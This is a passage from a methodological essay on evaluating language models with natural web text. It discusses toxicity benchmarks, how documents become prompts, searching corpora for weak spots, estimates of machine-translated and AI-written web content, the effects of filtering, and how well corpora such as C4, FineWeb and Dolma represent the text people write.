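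Researchers have also trained models on these prompts. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) used 85,000 of them to train a model, with one minus the Perspective score as the reward, and then tested it on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the same set. A good result shows that the model learned to score well on this classifier when completing this kind of half-sentence, but it is weaker evidence about how the model handles other natural text.

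The most immediate problem is that Perspective API, the classifier, will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement and criticise the field's dependence on a single proprietary tool. After that date, testers can still score outputs from the prompts with another classifier, but they can't compare the results directly with six years of published figures.

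### What changes when a document becomes a prompt

RealToxicityPrompts cuts each sentence at its midpoint. This is realistic for autocomplete systems, which Gehman and colleagues had in mind, because people typing an email do stop halfway through sentences, but it is unrealistic for most other uses.

Where a passage is cut to make a prompt can contribute to the model's failure. Among the prompts on which every model produced highly toxic text, the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a set phrase, such as "full of". These leave the model a narrow choice of continuations, some of them rude. Cutting the same sentence two words later would have completed the set phrase and might have prevented the failure. A tester can check for this by cutting the same passage at several points, including the end of a sentence, and seeing whether the model still fails.

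A 12-token prompt also lacks the headline, the site's name and everything before the sentence. On the original page, these may make clear that an insult is a quotation in a court report or a line from a comedy. At least 10% of the 1,225 worst prompts came from unreliable news sites or from Reddit communities that Reddit had banned or restricted, but the prompts don't indicate this.

CTRL gives some evidence of how much naming a text's source affects a model's output. Without a prompt, the Wikipedia code made CTRL's output markedly less toxic than that of the other models. The code had only a small effect when a non-toxic half-sentence of web text followed it. The chance of a toxic continuation was then 44%, compared with 50% under the web code. Real headlines and preceding paragraphs might have a larger effect, because the code is a single token and was usually wrong in this test, where the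 sentences came from web pages of all kinds.

Current models accept long inputs, so a tester has little reason to use such short fragments. Keeping the title, the address and the preceding paragraphs takes some computing time but preserves more of what made the text natural. Longer outputs also give a model more chances to produce something toxic. Gehman and colleagues allowed 20 tokens per continuation and Du and colleagues allowed 100, so toxicity rates from the two tests aren't comparable even on identical prompts.

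#### Web text in the user's turn

With a chat model, the tester must decide where in the conversation to put the passage. Pasting it in as the user's message is simplest, but people rarely send half a sentence from a news article with no request attached, and the model may reply with a question about what the user wants.

A scorer would count that reply as a success. Similarly, Du and colleagues gave an empty continuation a toxicity score of zero, reasoning that it could represent a chatbot declining to respond. This is reasonable for counting toxic outputs, but it means a model can score low because it didn't treat the passage as something to continue, even if it would have written toxic text had it done so. This may explain part of the improvement that *DecodingTrust* found in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, alongside any real reduction in toxicity.

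The tester can instead add an instruction to each passage, such as "Continue this text" or "Summarise the following". This gives the model a clear task, and people do send messages of this form. But if the tester attaches the same instruction to 10,000 passages, a failure that recurs across many of them might still depend on that instruction. Using several instructions, worded as users would word them, gives some protection against this.

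Testers can also look for documents that already contain a request, such as forum questions, letters to advice columns or posts asking whether a calculation is right. A person wrote both the request and the text around it, so the tester needs to add almost nothing. These documents are written for other people rather than a chatbot, and they are a small and unusual part of any corpus. But they seem the best source for testing a failure like Haiku's false corrections, because that failure only arises when someone asks for something to be checked.

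The way a corpus document is turned into a prompt affects what a failure shows. If a chat model replies abusively to a pasted half-sentence, it has failed on text that nobody wrote to provoke it. To show that the model fails on a message someone might plausibly send, the tester needs a prompt that would be natural as a chat message, and most corpus documents would not be.

### Searching the corpus for weak spots

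A tester can avoid much of this trouble by giving the model whole existing documents instead of asking it to write. The model assigns a probability to each token, so the tester can find the places where it gives a low probability to what the person wrote.

In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) built a search of this kind to find kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. They took about 80 million words from Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, using six of its sources: Common Crawl, C4, code, academic papers, Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg books.

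Tjuatja and Neubig recorded 770 numbers for each word. The first 768 come from a separate model, Longformer, and represent the word's meaning and use in context. The last two are the probabilities that the two models under comparison assigned to the word. These two would have hardly any influence among the other 768, so Tjuatja and Neubig scaled them up to account for 70% of the total magnitude.

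They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each of these records from an average of about 50 of its 3,000 learned features per word. A feature might respond to "were" in phrases like "if you were", or to exclamation marks after emotional statements. For each feature, they collected up to 50 words that activated it most strongly. They kept the feature only if the two models' probabilities for those words had a median gap of more than 0.1 or typically differed by a factor of more than about 2.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a label for each group of words, and the researchers corrected or discarded labels that didn't fit.

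The search found differences that averages don't show. Perplexity, the usual summary, is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives to each word, so lower is better. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter base model had a perplexity of 9.9 on this text, and its chat version had 13.9. But 17 of the 26 features that separated them favoured the chat version, mostly in dialogue, narrative style and common grammatical constructions. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size had almost equal perplexity, but more features separated them than in any other comparison.

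This procedure leaves the documents nearly intact, so it weakens the first premise less than cutting sentences in half does. It has two other limits.

This sample, too, contains natural documents in unnatural proportions. Even if it has 1,000 documents from each of the six sources, its 80 million words average more than 13,000 per document, far more than an ordinary web page has, so books must supply a large part of the text. The features support this, since they include tabs before quotation marks in old novels, Project Gutenberg web addresses, double commas in parish registers and the archaic spelling "to-morrow". These are real differences between the models, but a search of emails would have found a different list.

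A low probability is also not in itself a failure, because a model that assigns a low probability to "to-morrow" may still answer every question about a Victorian novel correctly. Tjuatja and Neubig raised this issue and tested whether their features carry over to text that the models write. They picked eight strings, such as tabs, commas and "https", from features that favoured the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 or OLMo 2 model. They sampled 500 texts from each model without a prompt and checked whether the favoured model used the string more.

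Six of the eight comparisons were significant at the 5% level. Dividing the threshold by eight to allow for the number of tests leaves only three: tabs, commas and "https". The "morrow" of "to-morrow" never appeared in the 500 texts, but in a larger batch of 5,000 it appeared 20 times for Llama and never for OLMo, as predicted. This is moderate evidence that differences in prediction of formatting and spelling also appear in the models' writing. To test for wrong answers or refusals, a tester would have to turn the passages into prompts, and a search like this is better seen as a way to choose which passages to try.

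### Random text for comparing two models

In the fourth use, the text's content is meant to be irrelevant. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out what a model had been finetuned on (trained further on a specialised dataset) without seeing that dataset. They ran both the original and the finetuned model on the first five tokens of each of 10,000 samples from a pretraining corpus.

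At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. Write *h*ⱼ(*x*) for the activation in the middle layer at position *j* of text *x*. For each of the five positions, Minder and colleagues computed the average difference

δⱼ = average over *x* of [ *h*ⱼ(*x*) after finetuning − *h*ⱼ(*x*) before finetuning ].

Averaging over 10,000 samples tends to remove anything specific to one text, leaving the change that finetuning made everywhere. Researchers translated this change into the tokens it corresponds to. They also added an enlarged copy of it to the finetuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke, a model finetuned on false facts about baking cakes then produced something like a baking manual.

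To measure how informative the activation results were, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both versions of the model. The agent identified the broad purpose of the finetuning for 30 of 33 models (91%). An agent without the activation results succeeded on only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The samples only have to be varied and unrelated to the finetuning data. They don't have to represent any population, and it would hardly matter if programs had written some of them. The main text describes them as random web data from "a pretraining corpus" without naming the corpus. It names C4 only for a separate experiment, in which Minder and colleagues greatly weakened the traces by mixing ordinary web text into the finetuning data.

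Still, the samples can't show that two models behave alike in general. Ordinary chat training changes a model's behaviour a great deal, yet the same method found little or no trace of it. Although a clear difference on random text is informative, finding none is weak evidence about how the models compare in contexts that users care about.

### Choosing a corpus

Besides size and selection, corpora differ in how recent they are, who may use them and which models were trained on them. The Common Pile is a newer collection that contains only public-domain and openly licensed text. Dates are for the release described. "ODC-By" is an open-data licence that requires attribution.

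| Corpus | Contents | Latest text | Licence | Models trained on it include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | About 8 million English pages of more than 128 tokens, linked from Reddit | 2019 or earlier | CC0, for the collection | RoBERTa, CTRL |
| C4 | 154 billion tokens of filtered web pages | 2019 | ODC-By | T5 |
| The Pile | 286 billion tokens; web pages, papers, books, code and more | 2020 | None that covers the whole | GPT-J, Pythia |
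| Dolma, first version | About 3 trillion tokens; web pages, papers, books, code | 2023 | ODC-By | OLMo |
| Dolma 3 Mix | 5.9 trillion tokens; web pages, academic PDFs, code | 2024 | ODC-By | Olmo 3 |
| FineWeb | 15 trillion tokens of filtered web pages | 2024 | ODC-By | Small trial models by its makers |
| FineWeb-Edu | About 1.3 trillion tokens from FineWeb | 2024 | ODC-By | SmolLM |
| Common Pile | About 8 terabytes; papers, code, public documents and more | 2025 or earlier | Open licences or public domain, item by item | Comma |

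The licence on a web corpus usually covers the collection, not the copyright in the individual pages. This rarely prevents private testing, but it can matter if the tester wants to publish the prompts. The Common Pile avoids most of this problem, but it covers less of the web because ordinary blogs, shops and forums seldom put an open licence on their text.

Researchers give few reasons for their choice of corpus. Gehman and colleagues, who give the fullest account, chose OpenWebText for three reasons. It contained sentences at every level of toxicity, which they needed for their four bands. It was also the open replica of the private corpus used to train GPT-2, one of the models they tested, so they could search it for the origins of the toxicity. Finally, its documents came with web addresses, which OpenAI's own corpus lacked, so they could check pages against ratings of news sites and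 records of banned Reddit communities.

A corpus that matches the model's training data helps to explain why the model fails, but the model is more likely to have already seen the test text. A tester who only wants to know whether a failure occurs on unseen text should prefer a corpus that doesn't match.

Tjuatja and Neubig describe Dolma as open and diverse but don't argue for it over other corpora. Diversity suits a search for differences, since a narrow corpus would miss many of them. Minder and colleagues give no reason for using C4, but they hardly needed one for mixing in unrelated text.

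Many later researchers used OpenWebText only because it is the source of RealToxicityPrompts, which they chose because it was the standard benchmark or because earlier work had used it. *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, for example, follows the setup of previous studies. A decision that made sense for GPT-2 in 2020 therefore still determines which web pages appear in tests of much later models. The original reasons don't apply to most of those models, whose training data only their developers can inspect.

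Testers probably also choose corpora for convenience. Hugging Face offers ready-made random samples of FineWeb, the smallest of about 10 billion tokens, which a tester can load with a line or two of code. Random samples have an advantage over hand-picked sets because they keep the corpus's proportions. Clean text is convenient too, since menus and broken markup make outputs harder to judge, but the cleaning can remove contexts that a test needs. C4 would have been a poor source for RealToxicityPrompts because of its "bad words" filter, and a model that never failed on C4 text might still fail on the comment sections that the filter removed.

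## Whether the text is natural and written by people

The argument's second premise, that the text is natural and human, means that a person wrote the text, that they wrote it for some reason other than testing a model, and that nobody has since selected or altered it in a way that affects the result. Some common kinds of web text meet only some of these conditions.

| Text | Written by a person | Not written as a test | Not selected or altered since |
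|---|---|---|---|
| Product page filled in from a template | Only the template | Yes | Yes, though thousands of near-copies may exist |
| Machine-translated page | Only the original | Yes | No, a program reworded every sentence |
| Forum post that its writer edited with a chatbot | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Benchmark question copied to a forum | Usually | No | No, someone moved it out of the benchmark |
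| Page kept because a classifier rated it educational | Yes | Yes | No |

For the weak conclusion, the writer's purpose matters more than whether the writer was a person. An AI-written mattress advert isn't meant to make a language model fail, so a failure on it is still unprovoked, although it isn't a failure on human text. A person wrote the benchmark question, but probably to be hard for models, so a failure on it is probably provoked. If a student posts the question to ask for help, the rest of the post is natural, but the question alone may cause the failure.

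It is unclear whether a post edited with a chatbot counts as written by a person. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix their spelling has still written the post, but a person who gives it three bullet points and publishes the 400 words it returns has mostly not written them.

### Duplicates, templates and test questions

Elazar and colleagues ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora. They found duplicates by comparing hashes of each document's full text. In the Pile, 139 million of the 211 million documents had at least one exact copy, largely because its makers deliberately included some sources several times. About half of RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model, consisted of duplicates. The most common document in OSCAR, another web corpus, was a notice about registering before logging in, with 1.8 million copies. C4 had no exact duplicates because its makers had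 removed them.

Duplicated pages are still text that people wrote, so duplication mostly reduces the effective sample size. Templated pages are a bigger problem for naturalness, and hashing misses them because each page differs slightly. Elazar and colleagues found them by plotting document lengths. The number of documents should vary smoothly with length, so a spike at one exact length suggests that many pages share a template. In C4, the documents at these spikes included pages from a phone-number lookup site, snippets of JavaScript, and pages that shuffled the same keywords, probably to attract search engines.

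About two million documents in the Pile, nearly 1% of the total, are exactly 8,194 characters long. They were cut off at that length and come from DeepMind Mathematics, a set of school-level questions that a program generated for training and testing models. A tester who searched the Pile for arithmetic problems to give Haiku would therefore find many that no person wrote and that researchers had intended as a test.

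Elazar and colleagues also searched four corpora for the test questions of 82 benchmark datasets. For 15 of the datasets, at least 5% of the questions appeared in one or more of the corpora, and RedPajama contained every question from COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect. They counted a question as present if all its parts appeared somewhere in a single document, so some matches may be accidental. If a match is real, a model trained on that corpus has probably encountered the question in training.

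An automated classifier flagged toxic language in 1% to 16.5% of documents, depending on the corpus. For a tester, an abusive comment that someone wrote in anger is still natural text, though the makers of a corpus may regard it as a flaw.

### Machine translation

Free machine translation has been online since 1997, so no Common Crawl snapshot predates it. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) estimated how common it is on the web, using translated sentence pairs that other researchers had mined from 32 snapshots taken between 2017 and 2020. They merged pairs that shared a sentence, so the pairs "hello"/"hola" and "hello"/"olá" became one group in three languages. This gave 6.4 billion distinct sentences in 90 languages, 57.1% of which belonged to groups of three or more languages.

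That figure is a share of translated sentences, not of the web. Of the distinct English sentences in the snapshots, 9.4% had a translation in at least one other language, as did 17.5% of the French ones. These percentages include both originals and translations, because the method can't distinguish them.

The evidence that machines did the translating is indirect. A model that rates translations gave sentences in two-language groups an average score of 74.5, compared with 68.3 for those in groups of eight or more, and scores fell in all eight translation directions that Thompson and colleagues checked. Human translations have no obvious reason to get worse as the number of languages grows, but a site that appears in twenty languages probably used a program. The data may overstate the extent of machine translation, because the tool that matched the sentence pairs is biased towards machine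 output over human translation.

Machine translation is probably a small problem for testers who work in English. Thompson and colleagues searched for the sources of 100 English opinion sentences that existed in many languages. Most came from low-quality articles, such as six tips for new boat owners, that showed no sign of having been translated into English. Machine translation then carried the text into other languages. In the ten languages with the least text, a translated sentence appeared in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. Thompson and colleagues conclude that a large fraction of all web text in languages with less text is machine-translated. Testers who work in those languages therefore can't assume that a speaker of the language wrote a given passage.

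### Text written with AI

Text from language models is a newer impurity, and its share is growing quickly. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest measurement, using a sample of 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and August 2026. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) covers 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) samples new websites from the Internet Archive. All three count AI-edited text as well as fully AI-written text. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) uses a stricter test, counting only whole sites dominated by AI text.

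| Source | Texts counted | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with at least 500 characters of main text, all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages | July 2026 | About 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
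| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English websites | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* | Sites first crawled in 2024 or 2025 | 2025 | 10% of sites |

The estimates differ partly because of the age of the pages. A snapshot contains pages from many years, so AI text makes up a smaller share of it than of new writing. The Next Web (2026) makes this point about Pew's two figures, roughly 10% for the whole snapshot and more than a third for new pages. The higher figure is less certain because only 10 to 15% of Pew's pages had a publication date, and those pages aren't a random subset.

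#### How the detectors err

Visokay and colleagues used two detectors. Open Pangram is a small language model finetuned on labelled examples of human and AI text. Binoculars needs no such examples and flags text that language models predict unusually well. The two detectors can disagree widely about texts of mixed authorship. Of 258 texts that people wrote with a model, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%, so whether the chatbot-edited forum post counts as AI text may depend on the detector.

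Because detectors make mistakes in both directions, the share of pages they flag is not the share that contain AI text. Let *θ* be the true share, *S* the chance that the detector flags an AI page and *F* the chance that it flags a human one. Then

flagged share = *θS* + (1 − *θ*)*F*, so *θ* = (flagged share − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

Visokay and colleagues estimated the false-positive rate, *F*, from 30 snapshots taken before 2022, in which almost every flag must have been a mistake. Open Pangram's rate was 4.5% on English-only pages but 28.5% on pages that mixed English with another language. They estimated *S* from labelled collections, where Open Pangram detected 72% of AI text in an English benchmark and only 36% in other languages. With the English figures, if the detector flags 25% of the pages in a sample, about 30% would actually be AI pages. Their full model extends this correction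 by letting the false-positive rate vary with a page's language, length and kind of site.

The overall share of AI-written text is estimated at between 22.9% and 24.4%, but the uncertainty is probably larger than that range suggests. The fitted model implies that Binoculars did hardly better than chance on real web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram. Nobody has a labelled sample of AI-written web pages, so *S* must come from benchmarks, some of which use text from 2023 models. If Open Pangram catches a higher proportion of AI text on the web than in the benchmarks, the true share is lower than estimated.

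Pew Research Center's lower figure is another reason for caution. Both teams ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages from the summer of 2026, but Pew's share for English pages, 10%, is less than a third of the other team's. Pew used a different cut-off and didn't correct the flagged share for detector errors. Its detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it also missed 28% of AI text, correcting for both errors would raise Pew's share to only 13%.

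Page length may explain more of the gap. Visokay and colleagues excluded 42% of the archive's page captures as too short or unreadable, while Pew mentions no minimum length in its methodology. If Pew included such pages and flagged almost none, the corrected share among its longer pages would be a little over 20%. Pew also used Common Crawl's plain-text files, in which menus may dilute the main text. Until someone explains the difference, a tester should allow for between a tenth and a third of the English pages in a mid-2026 snapshot.

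#### Where AI text is, and whether a tester can remove it

AI text is spread unevenly across the web. Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5% of .com pages but about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. It was also more common on sites with few links, such as those of small businesses, than on the most central ones. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written or AI-assisted sites were more similar to each other than other sites were, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. A sample with many such pages would therefore contain fewer complaints, for example, for testing how a model handles them.

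Discarding the pages a detector flags only partly solves the problem. If 33% of pages contain AI text and the detector has Open Pangram's English error rates, about one in eight of the remaining pages would contain AI text. The detector would also discard pages written by people, and it would discard some people's pages more often than others'. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), one public detector flagged 81.4% of Kazakh passages written by people.

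Detectors have also mistaken non-native writers' English for AI text. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. AI assistance made the detectors less likely to flag the essays. Schnell notes that current detectors may do better. A tester who relies on one should still check it first on text that is similar to the sample and known to be written by people.

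### Older snapshots

A simpler solution is to use text that a crawler collected before 2022. A page can't be newer than the snapshot it appears in, so the tester doesn't have to guess from its style whether a person wrote it. When Visokay and colleagues ran a commercial detector on 20,100 pages from these older snapshots, it flagged two. OpenWebText, C4 and the Pile are old enough. FineWeb extends into 2024, when about 7% of .com pages contained AI text, but a tester can choose documents from its earlier snapshots.

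Older snapshots still contain templates and machine translation, and their text is out of date. A page from 2019 can't contain references to the COVID-19 pandemic or questions about a phone released last year. Its facts may also have changed, so a judge marking answers about the current prime minister needs the passage's year.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022 to measure how the age of pretraining data affects performance. They finetuned each model on five tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers, and tested it on text from different years. Each year between the pretraining data and the test text lowered performance by about 0.4 points on average, even when the finetuning data came from the same period as the test text.

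Performance fell whether the test text was older or newer than the pretraining data, but it fell more steeply when the text was newer. A current model tested on text from 2019 is in the older-text case, where the drop is smaller. If the loss grew evenly and applied to today's much larger models, seven years at 0.4 points a year would still lower performance by nearly 3 points, but the experiment shows neither. The average effect was about five times as large in the 1.5-billion-parameter models as in the 20-million-parameter ones, so it could be larger still in current models. The age of the text probably matters much less for tasks that depend little on time, such as checking a sum.

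### What filters do to natural text

Filtering changes which pages a tester sees, though not who wrote them. To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. They trained a classifier on these ratings, ran it on all of FineWeb and kept the pages that scored at least 3, which left about 9% of the tokens. A threshold of 2 keeps 36%, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

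People may have written every page in FineWeb-Edu, but the pages were selected using a language model's ratings. Zhang and colleagues took the web pages in their context experiment from this set, so their result for web text applies to rather textbook-like pages.

The effect on a failure rate follows from Bayes' rule:

rate on kept pages = rate on all pages × P(kept | failure) / P(kept).

If a filter keeps 9% of all pages but only 3% of the pages on which the model fails, the measured failure rate drops to a third of what it was. The rate stays the same only if the filter keeps those pages as often as the others.

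It is hard to guess whether a filter will raise or lower the rate. Longpre and colleagues examined a quality filter that Google used for its PaLM and GLaM models, which favours text resembling books and Wikipedia. It gave low scores to academic papers, biomedical text and code, none of which is bad writing in the ordinary sense. It rated text with high toxicity scores above text with low ones, partly because books tend to be well edited but contain strong language and sex. In C4, the toxic documents were 2.5 times as long as the average, so a filter that removes toxic text also removes a disproportionate number of long documents.

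The effects on models were equally unexpected. Removing either the lowest-quality or the highest-quality text made models produce more toxic output. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a filter's effects cannot be predicted from the characteristics of the text. They studied training, but testers have similar difficulty inferring a filter's effect on failure rates from its description.

Developers have good reason to keep filtering, because in the same experiments, removing the lowest-quality 9% of C4 improved question-answering scores by 2.5% on average.

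Some cleaning also alters the pages that remain. C4's punctuation rule, for example, may leave a recipe with its instructions but without its list of ingredients. If a model then gives the wrong quantity of flour, it has failed on a text that the recipe's author never published. After such a failure, the tester can run the model on the original page, if it still exists.

### How much impurity each conclusion tolerates

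The weak conclusion requires only one failure on a natural passage, so it can hold even if most of the corpus is machine-made. If a third of the passages are unnatural and failures occur at random, the chance that ten failing passages from unrelated pages are all unnatural is (1/3)¹⁰, or about one in 59,000.

Failures may not be random, though. A model might fail only on garbled translations or lists of shuffled keywords, in which case all ten passages could be unnatural. The tester therefore has to read the failing passages, which is practical because there are usually few of them. Templates, keyword lists and copied test questions are fairly easy to recognise, especially with the page's address. Fluent AI text is harder to recognise, so the tester should also look for at least one failure on a page from before 2022.

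Reading the failures is less useful for estimating a failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 200 of 100,000 passages, and the tester reads those 200 and judges 120 of them natural. That gives the number of natural failures, but the rate also depends on how many of the other 99,800 passages are natural. If between 10% and 33% of the whole sample is AI text and the rest is natural, the failure rate on natural text is between 0.13% and 0.18%. The tester can report that range, or narrow it by judging a random sample of all the passages, to the extent that authorship can be judged.

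For some purposes, AI-written text should stay in the corpus. People who paste current web pages into a chat window also paste AI-written ones, so a rate meant to describe that use should include them.

Missing text is harder to deal with, because reading the passages a filter kept doesn't show how the model would have done on the ones it removed. For FineWeb-Edu, the removed pages hold more than 90% of FineWeb's text. The tester can sample removed pages from FineWeb, or from the Common Crawl snapshots behind it, but has to run new tests on them. Many pages in the raw crawl are also spam or boilerplate, which the tester may not want to count.

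## Whether the corpus represents the text people write

The argument's third premise is that the corpus represents the target population. The weak conclusion doesn't depend on this premise, but an estimate of a failure rate does, as does a claim that a model never fails on some kind of text.

### Naming the population

Linguists faced this problem before language models were pretrained on corpora, because they based dictionaries and grammars on them. Biber (1993), in *Representativeness in Corpus Design*, observed that researchers typically treat sample size, meaning the number of texts and the number of words from each, as the most important consideration. Under sampling theory, they should first define the target population and choose a method of sampling from it. This applies even to a corpus as large as FineWeb, which has 15 trillion tokens. A larger sample gives a more precise failure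 rate for whatever mix of text the crawl and the filters produced, but that mix may still not represent the target population.

Kilgarriff and Grefenstette (2003), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Web as Corpus*, responded to the common complaint that the web isn't representative by asking what it was supposed to represent. They concluded that it represents only itself, and that other corpora are no better in any well-understood sense. They also noticed that researchers accept the name of an established corpus without question as a label for the kind of text in it. Researchers probably treat C4 and the Pile the same way now.

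A corpus can also suit one test and not another. Egbert, Biber and Gray (2022) propose that representativeness depends on the research goal, including the linguistic feature being studied. Encyclopedia articles may be adequate for testing a failure that depends only on the subject of a question, but they won't be for one triggered by slang or bad spelling.

A tester could have at least four populations in mind.

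| Population | What counts as one item | Where a web corpus departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Text published online | Each public page | It lacks the pages that the crawler missed or the filters removed |
| Text read | Each reading of a text | A page with a million readers counts no more than one with none |
| Text typed | Each piece of writing | It lacks nearly all private writing |
| Text sent to language models | Each message to a model | People wrote its documents for other readers |

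The weight of a text can change enormously depending on whether we count its writers or its readers. Kilgarriff and Grefenstette give the example of an article in the *Times*, which has roughly one writer and several hundred thousand readers. Copies raise a similar problem, because it is unclear whether adapting and republishing a Reuters report is a new act of writing. Developers who remove duplicates have in effect decided that it isn't, although their aim was to train better models.

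FineWeb matches none of these populations exactly. Its makers removed duplicates only within each snapshot, so a page that stayed online unchanged for years can appear once for every snapshot that contains it. Its weight in the corpus therefore depends on how long it stayed online and how often the crawler revisited it.

Documentation of the filtering steps doesn't show whether a pretraining corpus represents the text people write, because it describes how the makers processed the crawl, not which population they were sampling. *Recent trends in corpus design and reporting*, a review of published practice, found that even linguists who build new corpora often fail to report their sampling method or the number of texts.

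### What a crawler can't collect

Kilgarriff and Grefenstette think it likely that people speak orders of magnitude more often than they write, yet most research has used written text because it is easier to gather. Someone testing a model that will answer dictated questions will therefore find little suitable text in a web corpus beyond transcripts.

Private writing is missing because a crawler can fetch only public pages. Emails, text messages, school essays, medical notes and contracts must make up a large part of what people type. Paywalled articles are mostly missing too, as is text that a site shows only in response to a search. Kilgarriff and Grefenstette called such search-only text the hidden web. MedLine, a medical database in the hidden web, held more than five billion words, about fifty times as many as the British National Corpus, a standard reference collection of British English.

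Hand-built corpora also have gaps. The British National Corpus happens to include cake recipes and research papers on "gastro-uterine diseases", but no car manuals or astronomy texts. A web corpus is large enough to include some of almost every kind of public writing, so it more often has a kind of writing in the wrong proportion than lacks it entirely.

The web also has an advantage over edited collections because people publish on it without a copy editor. Kilgarriff and Grefenstette found 70,900 pages with the spelling "I beleive", against more than four million with the correct spelling. People also misspell words in messages to a chatbot, so a tester needs some contexts that contain misspellings. Quality filters that favour edited prose reduce this advantage.

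Pretraining corpora represent languages very unevenly. Kilgarriff and Grefenstette estimated that in March 2001 one search engine's index held 77 billion words of English, 7 billion of German and 15 million of Welsh. Those figures are long out of date, and German was already gaining on English at the time. But several of the corpora that testers use most keep only pages that a classifier identifies as English, so they provide almost no evidence about how a model handles a question in Welsh, however many passages a tester draws.

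### African American Language

Even an English corpus can leave out dialects of English. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured how much African American Language (AAL) 12 pretraining corpora contain. AAL is a variety of English that many, but not all, African Americans use, and it has its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be driving" can describe a habit, and a speaker can leave out "is", as in "he running".

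Deas and colleagues ran a classifier over each corpus, or over samples from the largest ones, and counted the documents whose most likely label was AAL. The table converts their counts into documents per 100,000. The last column uses the rule for tests without failures to give the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for AAL documents. It assumes that a tester runs a model on 100,000 random documents, draws the expected number in AAL and sees no failure.

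| Corpus | Documents labelled AAL, per 100,000 | Upper bound on their failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.9 | 95%, from a single document |
| RedPajama | 7 | 35% |
| FineWeb | 28 | 10% |
| OpenWebText | 34 | 8% |
| C4 | 77 | 4% |
| The Pile, parts free of copyright | 78 | 4% |
| C4 before its "bad words" filter | 113 | 3% |
| Dolma | 125 | 2% |

For all 100,000 documents together, the bound would be 0.003%. A model could therefore pass a very large test on FineWeb-Edu and still fail on most of the AAL it encounters.

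Deas and colleagues found the highest share of African American Language (AAL) in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered pool of web text. They report a share of 0.18%, though their counts for the sample would give 0.39%. They call AAL underrepresented in every corpus compared with US demographics. This comparison is loose because people who speak AAL at home may write mainstream English on public websites. AAL is probably much more common in private messages than on public pages, so how far a corpus falls short depends on which population of text the tester wants it to represent.

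#### What the classifier found

The classifier was trained on tweets, and Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics to check its classification of 1,054 texts from C4. The annotators found identifiable features of AAL in 45% of the texts that the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those it gave 0.9 or more, so the classifier was wrong most often when it was most confident. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms and names of musicians such as Lil Wayne.

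When each range is weighted by its number of documents, about 42% of the C4 documents with a probability above 0.5 contain AAL. That doesn't necessarily make the counts in the table too high overall, because the classifier may also have missed AAL documents, and the annotators didn't look for those.

Annotators thought 51% of the texts with features of African American Language (AAL) were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and most of those didn't seem to them to be written by a person at all. The others included posts from company accounts that borrowed the dialect to sell something ("Ball out by clicking the link below") and forum posts that exaggerated it. About 12% of the documents labelled AAL in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Lyrics are natural text, but people don't usually write to chatbots in that style.

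If 42% of the labelled documents contain AAL and a native speaker wrote 49% of those, then an AAL speaker wrote about 200 of every 1,000 labelled documents a tester pulls from C4. If the same rates hold for the 77 labelled documents in a random 100,000, only about 16 remain, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 4% to 17%.

The annotators also judged 28.9% of the AAL texts in C4 inappropriate for a model to generate, and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. These figures are less reliable, because the three annotators agreed little about appropriateness and not at all about stereotypes. They agreed substantially about whether a native speaker had written a text, and that question matters more for testing.

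### Whose writing the filters keep

By Deas and colleagues' counts, C4's list of "bad words" removed 37% of the documents labelled African American Language (AAL) but only about 8% of all documents. Omitting "is" was the most common AAL feature before filtering but much less prominent afterwards, so a model that handles this omission poorly would score better on C4 than on the unfiltered pages.

Deas and colleagues also scored web pages from RedPajama-v2 with 16 automated filters. Thirteen were more likely to remove pages labelled AAL than pages labelled White Mainstream English. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experiment used pages to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8, and in C4 only about 30% of the pages labelled AAL at that threshold contained it. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the pages labelled AAL did not contain it, and filters should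 give low scores to those that are just lists of search terms.

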